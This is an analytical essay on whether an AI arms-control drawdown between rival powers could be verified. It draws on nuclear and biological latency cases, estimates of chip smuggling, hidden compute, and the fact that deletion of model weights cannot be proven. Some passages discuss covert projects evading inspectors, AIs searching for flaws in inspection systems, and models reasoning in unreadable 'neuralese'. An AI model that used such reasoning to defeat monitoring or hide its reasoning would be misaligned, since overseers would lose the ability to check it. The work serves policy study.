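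On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The NUS Middle East Institute's *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence* describes this as the ultimate failure of a deterrence system that Tehran had spent decades building. Nuclear latency was only one part of that system. The other parts, Iran's missiles and allied militias, had already failed.

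Iran had threatened to build a bomb if Israel attacked its nuclear sites. Zimmt (2026), in *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, finds that Iranians were still debating whether to do so in August 2026, more than a year after the first attack. Iran may have feared a third attack, or it may no longer have been able to finish a weapon. As far as outsiders can tell, an attacker who doubted that Iran would quickly carry out its threat has so far been right. This weakens the case for virtual deterrence because it suggests that a state may be least able to rebuild its arsenal just after the attack that was supposed to make it do so.

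Most commentators have concluded that Iran made a mistake by stopping at the nuclear threshold. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (2026), Brewer said he was confident that no country would want to copy Iran. Foreign Affairs' *The North Korean Way of Proliferation* argues that would-be nuclear powers will learn not to wait, because North Korea built its bomb and Iran didn't. The Soufan Center's *Unraveling the Regime?* (2025) expected the strikes on Iran to push it towards finished weapons.

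In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) still holds that Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are well placed to benefit from latency, because they can make the material for a bomb and hardly anyone thinks they are racing to build one. That may be true, but all three are also American allies. If nobody attacks Japan, it is hard to tell how much its plutonium deterred attack and how much the alliance did.

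An AI drawdown would differ from Iran's situation because Iran faced two nuclear-armed enemies that nobody had asked to disarm. They could destroy its plants without fearing that Iran would do the same to theirs. If two powers had both drawn down, each would have something to lose from a contest over who could rebuild, so Iran's experience is most relevant to a drawdown in which one side has given up much more than the other.

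### The Soviet Union's standby plants

Iran advertised much of what it could do, whereas the Soviet Union hid its ability to make biological weapons behind a treaty that banned them. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It came into force in 1975 with no inspectors, allowed peaceful work on dangerous microbes, and set no limit on factories that could grow them.

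The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories founded in the early 1970s and officially devoted to civilian medicine. Many biological agents lose potency in storage, so Soviet planners relied less on large stockpiles than on plants that could start production when war seemed likely. One such plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in 220 days. In peacetime these plants could stand idle or make something harmless, and a visitor might see only a large fermentation factory.

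The first public clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the size of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and never reached the main military laboratories.

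People sometimes cite the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that latency is harmless. Any country with a modern pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons, yet few have tried, and no one has won a decisive advantage by breaking the ban. The Soviet case partly supports this, because the Soviet Union had an enormous lead in biological weapons over the United States, which had given them up, and never turned that lead into a political victory.

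Nuclear weapons are probably a large part of the reason. The United States could have answered a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union gained little from its lead, and the United States lost little by giving up its own biological weapons. This would not hold if both sides relied on the prohibited weapon itself for their survival. The case is therefore reassuring about E, the time a violator needs to turn its capability into a lasting advantage, but only where the victim has another way to retaliate.

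The Soviet biological weapons programme is an alarming case for detection. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, yet it took a defector to reveal its scale, ten years after an accident that had killed dozens of people. The legitimate industry gave cover to the secret one, whereas Nephew hoped that in Iran it would help expose it. Inspectors and sales records might have helped detect the programme, but the Biological Weapons Convention provided for neither.

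American restraint also failed to reassure Soviet officials. The United States had publicly renounced biological weapons and destroyed its stocks, but Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he had believed for years that it was running a secret programme of its own. He changed his mind only after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991, and he emigrated to the United States the following year.

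### Warheads in storage

The closest thing to a working virtual arsenal is the reserve of nuclear warheads that the United States and Russia keep in addition to the ones they deploy. When the Clinton administration reviewed American nuclear policy in 1994, Russia's future was uncertain, and the Pentagon wanted to be able to reverse its planned cuts. It adopted what it called a hedge, which meant taking warheads off missiles but storing many of them instead of dismantling them, and keeping room on the missiles to put them back. A Minuteman III, for example, can carry up to three warheads, but by 2014 the United States had reduced every missile of this type to one.

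New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and didn't limit the number in storage. The American stockpile contained 3,748 warheads in September 2023, more than twice the limit on deployed warheads. Russia has a large reserve too. Bombers could take on stored weapons within days, but reloading submarines and silos would take months or years, so R has no single value even in this relatively simple case.

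The reserve seems to have made reductions easier to accept, because officials who worried about cutting too far knew they could reverse the cuts. Ford is very critical of virtual arsenals at zero, but thinks the idea is valuable for this purpose and may already have helped some countries reduce their forces. No one is known to have reloaded missiles on a large scale in the three decades after 1994. But the reserve has never had to deter anyone by itself, since both countries also had well over a thousand warheads ready for use. Those ready warheads were the "ballast" Blair wanted, and they removed most of the danger in being slow to reload.

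The reserve has also made the reductions easy to undo. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Eliason and Lynch, in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons, Arms Control, and a New Paradigm*, written before the treaty expired, warned that its end could contribute to a three-sided arms race as China expanded its forces. The treaty expired in February 2026, ending the cap on deployed warheads and any duty to report how many there were. If one side began reloading now, the other would have to find out through its own intelligence.

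China's growing arsenal adds a further difficulty. A reserve large enough to reassure Washington against Russia and China together is larger than either would think necessary against itself alone, so each could reasonably see it as preparation for a breakout. An AI drawdown between two powers would have the same problem if a third were close behind and had not joined.

### How far the cases apply to AI

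None of these cases involved two rivals giving up a decisive weapon together and then relying on their ability to rebuild it. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs, but it did so alone. Fuhrmann thinks his findings give some reason to believe that latent powers could still deter one another in a disarmed world, but this is an extrapolation, because almost all of his evidence comes from a world in which at least one country had nuclear weapons.

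This is less of a drawback for AI than for nuclear abolition. Powers that drew down their AI would presumably keep their nuclear weapons, at least at first, so a violator with better AI would still face a rival that could destroy its cities. The situation would then be more like the Soviet biological programme than a world without nuclear weapons. But the rival's nuclear weapons would offer little reassurance if the AI could find its submarines or disrupt its command systems. Fuhrmann, asked about AI at UCLA, said that any technology that makes a country less confident of its ability to strike back would probably be destabilising.

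The difference in speed between nuclear and AI programmes is harder to allow for. Fuhrmann reports that seven of the 18 countries that have tried to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium have succeeded. Those seven took an average of ten years to build a first demonstration plant and fifteen to build a large one. Rivals had years to assess such a programme, and the benefits that Fuhrmann measured appeared over six years. If the computation needed to train a given AI model halved every year, as in the earlier illustration, the same chips could do 64 times as much after six years, and a judgement of their owner's restraint would be long out of date. About fifteen months passed between the first signs of Iran's new weapons research and the Israeli attack, and a hidden AI project might finish in less time than that.

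A latent AI power would also find it harder to show restraint. A government with enriched uranium must still take several recognisable steps to build a bomb, such as shaping the metal and testing the explosives, and it can reassure others by visibly not taking them. A data centre that runs a permitted model can run a forbidden one without changes to the building. Negotiators would have to create such steps, for example by requiring reserve chips to be kept disconnected and far from a power supply, so that the other side could see any preparations to use them.

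## Chips: hidden stocks and declared reserves

Seals and disconnected power lines slow the use of chips that both governments know about, but they don't affect chips that one government never declared. The best evidence on how many chips can go uncounted comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

### How far a count can miss

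Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute.

Epoch AI estimated both how many smuggled chips left the legitimate market and how many were on sale in China. The two estimates should roughly agree, since every smuggled chip has to go through both stages. For the first, it collected public allegations from indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents over 2024 and 2025. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of this total. In one, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips, a charge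 that no court has yet upheld. In the other, reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may not have gone to China, and the estimate allows for that.

The total then depends on how much smuggling went unnoticed. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived. If investigators had found a quarter of the traffic, the true total would be 600,000. If they had found a tenth, it would be 1.5 million, and if 80%, under 190,000. This simplified calculation comes close to the published result for chips leaving the market, which has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The one-quarter detection rate is an educated guess, influenced by how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected.

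For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. It estimated that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an upper bound of 2.3 million. The two medians are close, but they are not fully independent evidence because both estimates include some of the same cases and probably some of the same chips.

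Inspectors who record only the number of chips can also miss most of the growth in computing capacity. On these estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000, while their total capacity tripled because smugglers moved to newer models.

Under a drawdown, the United States would have to judge whether China had declared all its chips. It doesn't know where the smuggled ones are, although China may know exactly. Published figures imply that China made or legally bought about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and adding the smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. If China declared 1.5 million, American officials could not show from this evidence that the declaration was false, even if the real number were nearly twice as high.

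Inspectors in a drawdown would have some advantages over export-control officials, who can't search Chinese data centres. But reporters found many of the sellers of smuggled chips because they were advertising for customers, which a government hiding its own chips would not need to do.

Officials have also miscounted unfinished chips. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, reports that Huawei bought more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a processor, before the American government found out. Plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, leaked almost six months before the restrictions took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. Negotiations over a drawdown would probably last longer than six months, and each side would know in advance what the other was going to count.

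A country's companies may also own chips abroad. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) says it is unclear how many chips the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms bought through a gap in American enforcement, though orders to Southeast Asia have surged. The guidance meant to close the gap lets firms that bought chips this way without a licence keep using them until further notice. Negotiators would have to decide whether a Chinese company's chips in Malaysia count towards China's floor, Malaysia's or neither.

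### What inspectors would rely on

New chips are easier to track than old ones. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI requires it. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors at a handful of factories could record nearly every new one as it left. Designers could also add features to the chips that help inspectors monitor them.

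MIRI's model treaty would have member countries' intelligence and police agencies search together for chips already in use. They would compare sales records and compulsory reports with electricity use, question whistleblowers, and visit suspected sites on demand. The treaty relies on the scale of frontier development, which takes thousands of expensive, specialised AI chips. A secret project big enough to be dangerous would therefore need a lot of equipment that appears in somebody's records.

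The smuggling cases partly support this argument. Prosecutors and reporters found large diversions, and once they had identified a repeat offender, they could often trace earlier shipments. However, they knew that a trade existed long before they could say how big it was, and the high estimate is still more than five times the low one. After a drawdown, inspectors might similarly be fairly sure that a rival was cheating but unable to say whether it had hidden 50,000 chips or 500,000.

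Harack and colleagues conclude that there are workable ways to verify an AI agreement, and that research done now would make them cheaper and less of a security risk. They are more pessimistic about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, because few governments would let a rival examine those devices. A drawdown that covered only large data centres would avoid most of this difficulty, but it would leave the chips in military equipment uncounted.

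Plan A, the US-Chinese deal described earlier, would move nearly all existing chips into licensed data centres that the other side could audit. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. But a violator's own AI might defeat it. Forethought worries that millions of AIs as capable as human experts could search for flaws in the inspection system, and proposes building all AIs to refuse such work.

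An AI Futures Project study of covert projects, quoted by a reader of the group's *Plan A* post on further research, assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That median is three times the size of the covert project in the *Plan A* scenario, and it does not account for the chance that somebody finds the project later. Even without unambiguous evidence, American officials might have strong suspicions and disagree about whether to act.

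The country with more chips can more easily hide a dangerous number of them, so the weaker party has more reason to insist on thorough inspections. Suppose the world has 200 million H100-equivalents, of which the United States holds 80% and China 8%. A hidden stock of 1.5 million would be about 9% of China's chips but less than 1% of America's. To be sure that neither side has hidden more than that, inspectors would have to trace about 91% of the chips in China and 99% of those in the United States.

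What a covert project could do with its chips depends on how much a shortage of compute slows it down. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a project with a tenth of the compute would take six times as long to go through an intelligence explosion, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. (The earlier calculations used Forethought's rounder figure of five.) On that best guess, a project with one-thirtieth of the leading companies' former compute would be about 14 times slower. An explosion that would have taken those companies a year would take the project between 6 and 22 years across the 80% interval.

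The group estimates that a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of winning in its scenario, and concludes that trying would not be worthwhile. A reader who quoted this estimate on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might cheat anyway, because the agreement would slow the United States down whether or not the secret project succeeded. The objection is sound but incomplete, because China would get that benefit just by signing. Cheating is therefore attractive if it adds a small chance of winning with little extra downside. A low chance of success deters cheating only if a violator would lose something it values when discovered, such as the agreement itself.

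### How long a training run takes

Limits on computing are meant to make secret training so slow that a violator gives up or gets caught. MIRI's proposed treaty would require owners to register any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. It would also prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is below the figures MIRI gives for two existing models, about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

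The limits fit together fairly well with today's methods. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, rates the H100 at about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation this is the 4 × 10¹⁴ used earlier, so 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would reach the lower threshold in 18 days and the upper one in five years. The owner of an unregistered group could break the rule on approval within weeks, but would have to run the chips for years to train a prohibited model.

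A more ambitious violator might want to carry out 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 25 times as many as GPT-4 took and 500 times MIRI's upper limit. This would take about 145 days on 100,000 H100s, which together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and about 2,500 years on 16 H100s.

Better methods shorten these times by reducing the number of operations a run needs. If that number falls to a third of its value each year, it is 27 times smaller after three years. If it falls to a sixteenth each year, it is 4,096 times smaller. The table shows how long a run would take if it began now and if it began three years later at each of these rates.

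| Hidden H100s | Today's methods | After three years at 3× a year | After three years at 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,500 years | 92 years | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 18 months | 4 days |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 5 days | 51 minutes |

The last column should not be taken literally for the larger stocks, because nobody has shown that methods could improve 4,096-fold without hitting some other limit. But it shows why inspectors can judge little from the size of a hidden stock without knowing how fast methods are improving. They could ignore 16 missing chips for a long time if methods improved threefold a year, but not if they improved sixteenfold.

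A violator can also wait for better methods before it starts training. With 16 chips and threefold progress, it would do best to wait about seven years and then train for eleven months, finishing in about eight years instead of 92. With sixteenfold progress, it would finish in three and a half years. These figures assume that so few chips have enough memory for the model and that researchers keep finding improvements that work at that scale, both of which are doubtful.

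Fixed limits weaken for the same reason. After three years of threefold annual progress, a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today, slightly more than GPT-4 took. To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²². With sixteenfold annual progress, the limit would have to fall to 2.4 × 10²⁰, which no inspectorate could enforce because a single H100 can carry out that many operations in a week. MIRI would let the parties change the thresholds, and admits that better methods could make its agreement less effective.

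A great deal depends on the true rate, and researchers disagree about it. *AI 2027*'s illustration uses a halving each year, which is slower than either rate in the table. The AI Futures Project is uncertain how far a compute shortage would slow an intelligence explosion, and says most of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

A drawdown would probably slow the rate at which AI methods improve. Developers find better methods largely by running experiments, and some of the most informative ones are very large. Developers with fewer chips could run fewer of these, and the agreement might restrict the research as well. A member of the AI Futures Project imagined a covert project making a ten- to hundredfold gain in a decade, which is only 1.3 to 1.6 times a year. At those rates, the owner of 16 chips who waited for the best moment to start would need between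 17 and 32 years, and the chips would probably not last that long.

A participant in the discussion of dismantling the chip industry expected less help from regulation, doubting that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half by supervising companies' research. In the participant's example, an Indian company publishes a technique that makes its AI more pleasant to use, and perhaps also smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, some of whom joined because a floating data centre was harming fish. By the time it works out what happened, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique. Even halving the pace would be useful, because threefold progress would become 1.7-fold and the owner of 16 chips would need about fifteen years instead of eight.

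A drawdown that relies on counting chips will work only for a limited time, because hardware will get cheaper unless research slows nearly to a stop. Astral Codex Ten argues that once someone can train a dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns, two governments that don't trust each other can no longer make an agreement they can check. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog expects analogue computers to begin replacing today's chips in the early 2030s, and thinks they might eventually run a current frontier model on about 20 watts. That forecast is speculative, and the new hardware would still have to come from a factory.

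### Chips kept in reserve

Each side could protect itself by keeping some declared chips switched off, to use only if the agreement failed. Plan A includes such a reserve, in the pre-deal proportions mentioned earlier. The table adds the share of all other countries to Forethought's 2040 figures.

| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working chips | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Stored chips | 80% | 8% | 12% |

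American negotiators would have reason to want this arrangement, because their country regains its old advantage if the agreement collapses and the working chips are lost. Chinese negotiators would see it as a penalty on China alone.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that detection takes three months and a decision takes one. Suppose also that the United States could regain a prohibited capability from its reserve in three months, while China, with a reserve a tenth the size, would work six times more slowly and need eighteen months. By the timing formula, if China cheats, the United States still finishes eleven months ahead. If the United States cheats, its lead is 4 + 18 − 3, or nineteen months. The reserves therefore strongly discourage China from breaking the agreement but hardly discourage the United States.

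Equal reserves would discourage both sides from cheating, because either violator would gain a lead of only four months. But the United States would have to accept permanent equality even if the agreement failed, and many Americans would consider that a worse risk than Chinese cheating. Forethought already thinks that Plan A strengthens China too much, because Chinese companies gain access to published algorithms and better chip technology that they would keep after a breakdown. It would prefer a version closer to today's balance of power. The parties might compromise by setting reserves according to how quickly each side could recover, rather than by how many chips it used to own, but they would then have to agree on a model of AI progress.

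Reserves based on past holdings also require an accurate count of those holdings. Plan A's 8% share for China is plausible but uncertain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's present share at about 11%, measured by electrical power, and the smuggling estimates imply a share of 7% to 13% at the end of 2025. The American reserve would be ten times as large as the Chinese one if China's share is 8%, but only about seven times as large if it is 11%.

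If a country's reserve depends on how many chips it had before the deal, its government has a reason to declare smuggled chips, because declaring them increases what it may keep. Under a flat limit, it may have to scrap any chips it declares. But basing reserves on earlier holdings also rewards anyone who buys chips during the talks, as Huawei did with memory, so negotiators would have to choose a past reference date and find reliable records for it.

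### Dry tinder

In July 2026 Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, compared Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with structures of dry tinder. The tinder is the growing stock of chips, which would make an intelligence explosion 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040, as mentioned earlier. Those figures assume that speed changes fivefold for each tenfold change in compute. The AI Futures Project's own estimate is sixfold, which raises them to 36 and about 1,300. An explosion that would otherwise have lasted a year would then take ten days in 2033 and about seven hours in 2040. The upper and lower ends of the group's range give about two hours and two and a half days for 2040.

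The extra chips would also let more projects start an intelligence explosion. By 2040 countries other than the United States and China would have 45% of the working chips, and each government would have to watch several possible violators. A government that feared any one of them might be tempted to move first.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson concedes that if an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster hardly makes things worse. But a shortage of chips may be all that prevents a software-driven explosion, and the risk of extinction on the current path may be closer to 10%. In that case, building up chips during a pause could cause the explosion that the pause was meant to prevent.

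Plan A adds to the stock of chips that could drive an intelligence explosion, while a drawdown reduces it, but only if the parties scrap the chips they take out of use. Suppose each side cuts its working chips to a hundredth of their former number. If it scraps the rest, an intelligence explosion on the remaining chips would be about 36 times slower, and a violator would have to build factories before it could go much faster. If it stores the rest, the explosion could run at the old speed as soon as somebody reconnects the power. A stored reserve would help an honest government recover quickly, but it would also let every party race quickly if the agreement broke down. Limiting how fast the chips can be reconnected would reduce this risk more than limiting how many each side may keep.

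The essay's alternative is to cap hardware and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. Governments would stop building AI chips and factories, leaving a violator much less unused capacity to divert to a prohibited purpose. The AI Futures Project accepts that such a plan might be easier to enforce than its own. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a participant who favours heavy restrictions on compute supply thought that these alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if algorithms kept improving. The participant who told the story about the Indian company also preferred this approach, because a government can find and count chips, factories and lithography machines far more reliably than it can judge whether a new technique is dangerous.

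The main drawback is reduced safety. With plenty of compute, developers can make an AI more capable by running a very large model that reasons in ordinary words, which people can read and check. With little compute, they would have more reason to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people can't read. Davidson calls this "a big deal", though he expects researchers will eventually have to learn to control such systems.

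The honest side faces a second disadvantage if its progress comes from software, because the methods may leak to a covert project. A covert project can't copy progress that comes from chips. A member of the AI Futures Project gave this as the reason Plan A deliberately increases compute and restricts algorithms. To reduce the risk of leaks, Davidson suggests better security as well as the scale-dependent methods mentioned earlier. The honest side also loses useful AI in the meantime. One participant in the discussion argued that a pause without more capable AI, or without heavy use of it for research, brings much less benefit than Plan A would.

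Davidson doesn't claim to know which approach is safer, but he would start with the hardware cap because it is easier to reverse. If governments found that nobody could trust systems that reason in neuralese, they could build more chips, though this would take some time. If they built the chips first and then found that they could not detect violations quickly, they would have to destroy extremely expensive data centres and factories. This is a good argument for choosing a low limit while both options are open. It is less useful to governments that already have a hundred million chips installed, because a low limit would require them to destroy expensive hardware from the start. They must either scrap chips that they may later want or guard a stock that grows more dangerous as methods improve.

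### How long a reserve lasts

Chips wear out. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion believed that most GPUs fail after about five years of use, though this was an impression and not a measurement. Even if only half of the working chips in a hidden stock failed every five years, an owner who couldn't replace them would have a quarter left after ten years and an eighth after fifteen.

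A covert project can then do only a limited amount of computing. A stock of 100,000 H100s that shrinks at this rate performs about 9 × 10²⁷ operations in its lifetime, no matter how long its owner waits. The invented threshold used earlier for automating AI research was 2 × 10²⁸, so the project would never reach it with today's methods. It could reach it if those methods became a little over twice as efficient, which would be a modest improvement over several years. The ageing of chips therefore protects the other side reliably only if the drawdown also slows research.

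Reserve chips are switched off and should last longer than chips in constant use, but they too lose value. If factories elsewhere keep producing better models, a reserve of old chips matters less and less to the balance between rivals. If the agreement has closed the factories, the old chips keep their relative value, but nobody can replace the ones that fail. The estimate that the industry would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild was also a participant's guess. If it is roughly right, a reserve would have to last at least that long to cover the gap. Nobody has tested whether modern AI chips survive that long in storage.

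A reserve that cannot be renewed could become destabilising as it ages. Suppose one government's chips are older or stored less well, and it expects to have hardly any working reserve in five years while its rival still has most of its own. Its position would be strongest now, so it would have a reason to end the agreement while its chips still worked. The parties could prevent this by keeping one or two factories open under joint inspection to replace failed chips one for one. A reserve of a million chips with a working life of ten years would need about 100,000 replacements a year. But those factories would shorten the time either side needs to rebuild the industry, and each government would want them on its own soil.

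## Stored model weights

A saved model lasts as long as somebody keeps copying it onto new drives, whereas chips wear out and only a factory can replace them. Of everything a drawdown leaves behind, a saved model is the least like a nuclear weapon, because a thief can duplicate it and the owner may never notice. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series on the race to build advanced AI, calls a model "just a large file of numbers on a server" and compares stealing one to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos.

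### Why nobody can prove deletion

After inspectors watch a government dismantle a warhead, they can still track the plutonium. They can weigh it, lock it up and compare it with what the country has produced. The comparison is rough, as the 2.8-tonne gap in the American accounts showed, but scientists can check it independently. For example, they can use trace elements in an old reactor's graphite to estimate how much plutonium the reactor made. A government that hides a warhead has to hide material that should appear in these accounts.

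Nobody can draw up similar accounts for weights. Chip and electricity records might show how many large models a country has trained, but not how many copies of each it has saved. A hidden copy also needs very few people to look after it. One official could keep a model on a drive in a safe, whereas the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, any of whom might have defected.

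An inspector can verify that a file has been erased from a single machine by sending enough random data to fill the machine's entire memory and then asking for it back. If the machine returns all of it, there was no room left for the file. But this works only if the inspector knows how much memory the machine has, and it doesn't check other machines for copies.

It is much easier to prove that somebody still has a file than to prove that they don't. An inspector can ask random questions that only a holder of the file could answer, without seeing the whole file. No such test can prove that the file is gone, because anyone who has it can pretend not to. Harack and colleagues include this unequal burden of proof among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements, and consider chips easier to control than data or algorithms because chips are physical. The AI Futures Project estimates that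 governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Finding 98.5% of the copies of a model's weights would achieve almost nothing, since a violator could make more from any copy that was missed.

Courts face a smaller version of this problem when a company has built a model from data it had no right to use. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in the North Carolina Law Review, proposes a test for whether it is fair to order such a model deleted, based on whether deletion is proportionate, how culpable the company was, the hardship to each side and the other remedies available. To check whether the company had obeyed, the court could question its engineers under oath and punish them for lying. Two rival powers have no such court above them, and the engineers would be working for the government under suspicion.

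### What a saved model supplies

A violator with a saved model can skip the training run. How much time this saves depends on the model and how many chips the violator has. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, released in July 2025, is a convenient example because its size is public. It has 235 billion weights but uses only 22 billion at a time. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. At the speed used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a single H100 would need about 380 years to repeat that training.

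A model performs roughly two operations per active weight for each token, or fragment of a word, that it writes. For Qwen3, that is 4.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, which is usually precise enough for running a model. If the chip reached only 5% of that speed because it spent most of its time fetching weights from memory, it would write about 2,250 tokens a second. That is enough to run 45 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each, with each copy writing more than ten times as fast as people speak.

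| Hidden H100s | Time to retrain the model | Copies a saved model could run at once |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 years | 720 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 months | 45,000 |
| 100,000 | 33 hours | 4.5 million |

The copies have to share chips. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 235 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running even one copy takes at least three or four chips. Fewer copies would fit if each had to keep long documents in memory, as it might when doing research.

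MIRI's draft treaty would let an owner keep 16 H100s without registering them. Retraining Qwen3 on those chips would take far too long, but they could run hundreds of copies of it as soon as the owner installed the saved weights. A violator with 100,000 chips would save little more than a day by having kept Qwen3. Saved weights therefore matter most to a violator that has few chips or wants a much larger model. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though it marks this figure as speculative. By the earlier calculation, that training would take 145 days on 100,000 H100s and 40 years on 1,000. A violator with 1,000 hidden chips could have a model of that class only if it had saved or stolen one.

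A saved model is only part of an AI programme. It needs software written for the chips it runs on, so a government that had trained a model on Nvidia chips might have to adapt that software before using Huawei's. The model lacks information about events after its training and may not be able to use newer tools. If it falls short of the prohibited capability, the violator also has to improve it, which takes more training and either people who know how to do it or a saved model that can do their work. But further training usually costs much less than the original run, and the violator can use any better methods found since.

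Weights can also survive an attack on the data centres that use them. Forethought worries that a violator could copy out its weights and research findings just before a rival destroyed its chips, and would then have a decisive head start in the race to rebuild. In the timing formula, the attack would delay the violator by the time it took to find new chips, but not by the time it took to retrain its model.

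### How long a saved model stays useful

While research continues, old models lose value quickly. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126, and its training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scores 146, although its training took a fifth as many operations. A government that had hidden a copy of GPT-4 in 2023 could have downloaded DeepSeek-V3.2, a far better model, less than three years later.

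But if both sides stop developing AI, nothing overtakes the last models they built before the drawdown. Suppose one side secretly keeps a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and the agreement prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴, as MIRI proposes. The saved model took 500 times as much computation as a new run may use. If better methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, a permitted run could match the saved model after about six years, or nine if they halve it each year. A member of the AI Futures Project imagined slower progress for a covert project, a gain of ten to a hundred times in a decade. At those rates, matching the saved model would take between about 13 and 27 years.

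Slowing research makes hidden chips less dangerous, because they take longer to train a powerful model, but it lets a hidden model keep its advantage for longer. A joint successor that kept improving would reduce that advantage, provided the honest side could still use it after the agreement broke down. But some dangers depend on what the hidden model can do, however far behind it has fallen. A model that could help design a new pathogen on the day of the drawdown could still do so twenty years later, and only better defences would make it less dangerous.

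### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. According to Epoch AI, the most capable of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the gap at three months and 7 points, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it has widened slightly since October 2025. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship eight months earlier, scores slightly less, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

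Open models are also becoming more useful for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody did anything economically valuable with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025. They think the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and computer tasks that have made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

No government can recall these models, because copies are on private machines all over the world. A drawdown could restrict the chips that run them, but each side would still have access to weights at least as good as the best published model. This limits what a violator gains by hiding a closed model. At the pace of early 2026, the hidden copy would be about four months ahead of the best model its rival could download. The true gap may be larger, since developers can train their models to do well on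 public benchmarks and the most advanced closed models may still be unreleased. A four-month lead would also matter much more if AI had begun to speed up AI research.

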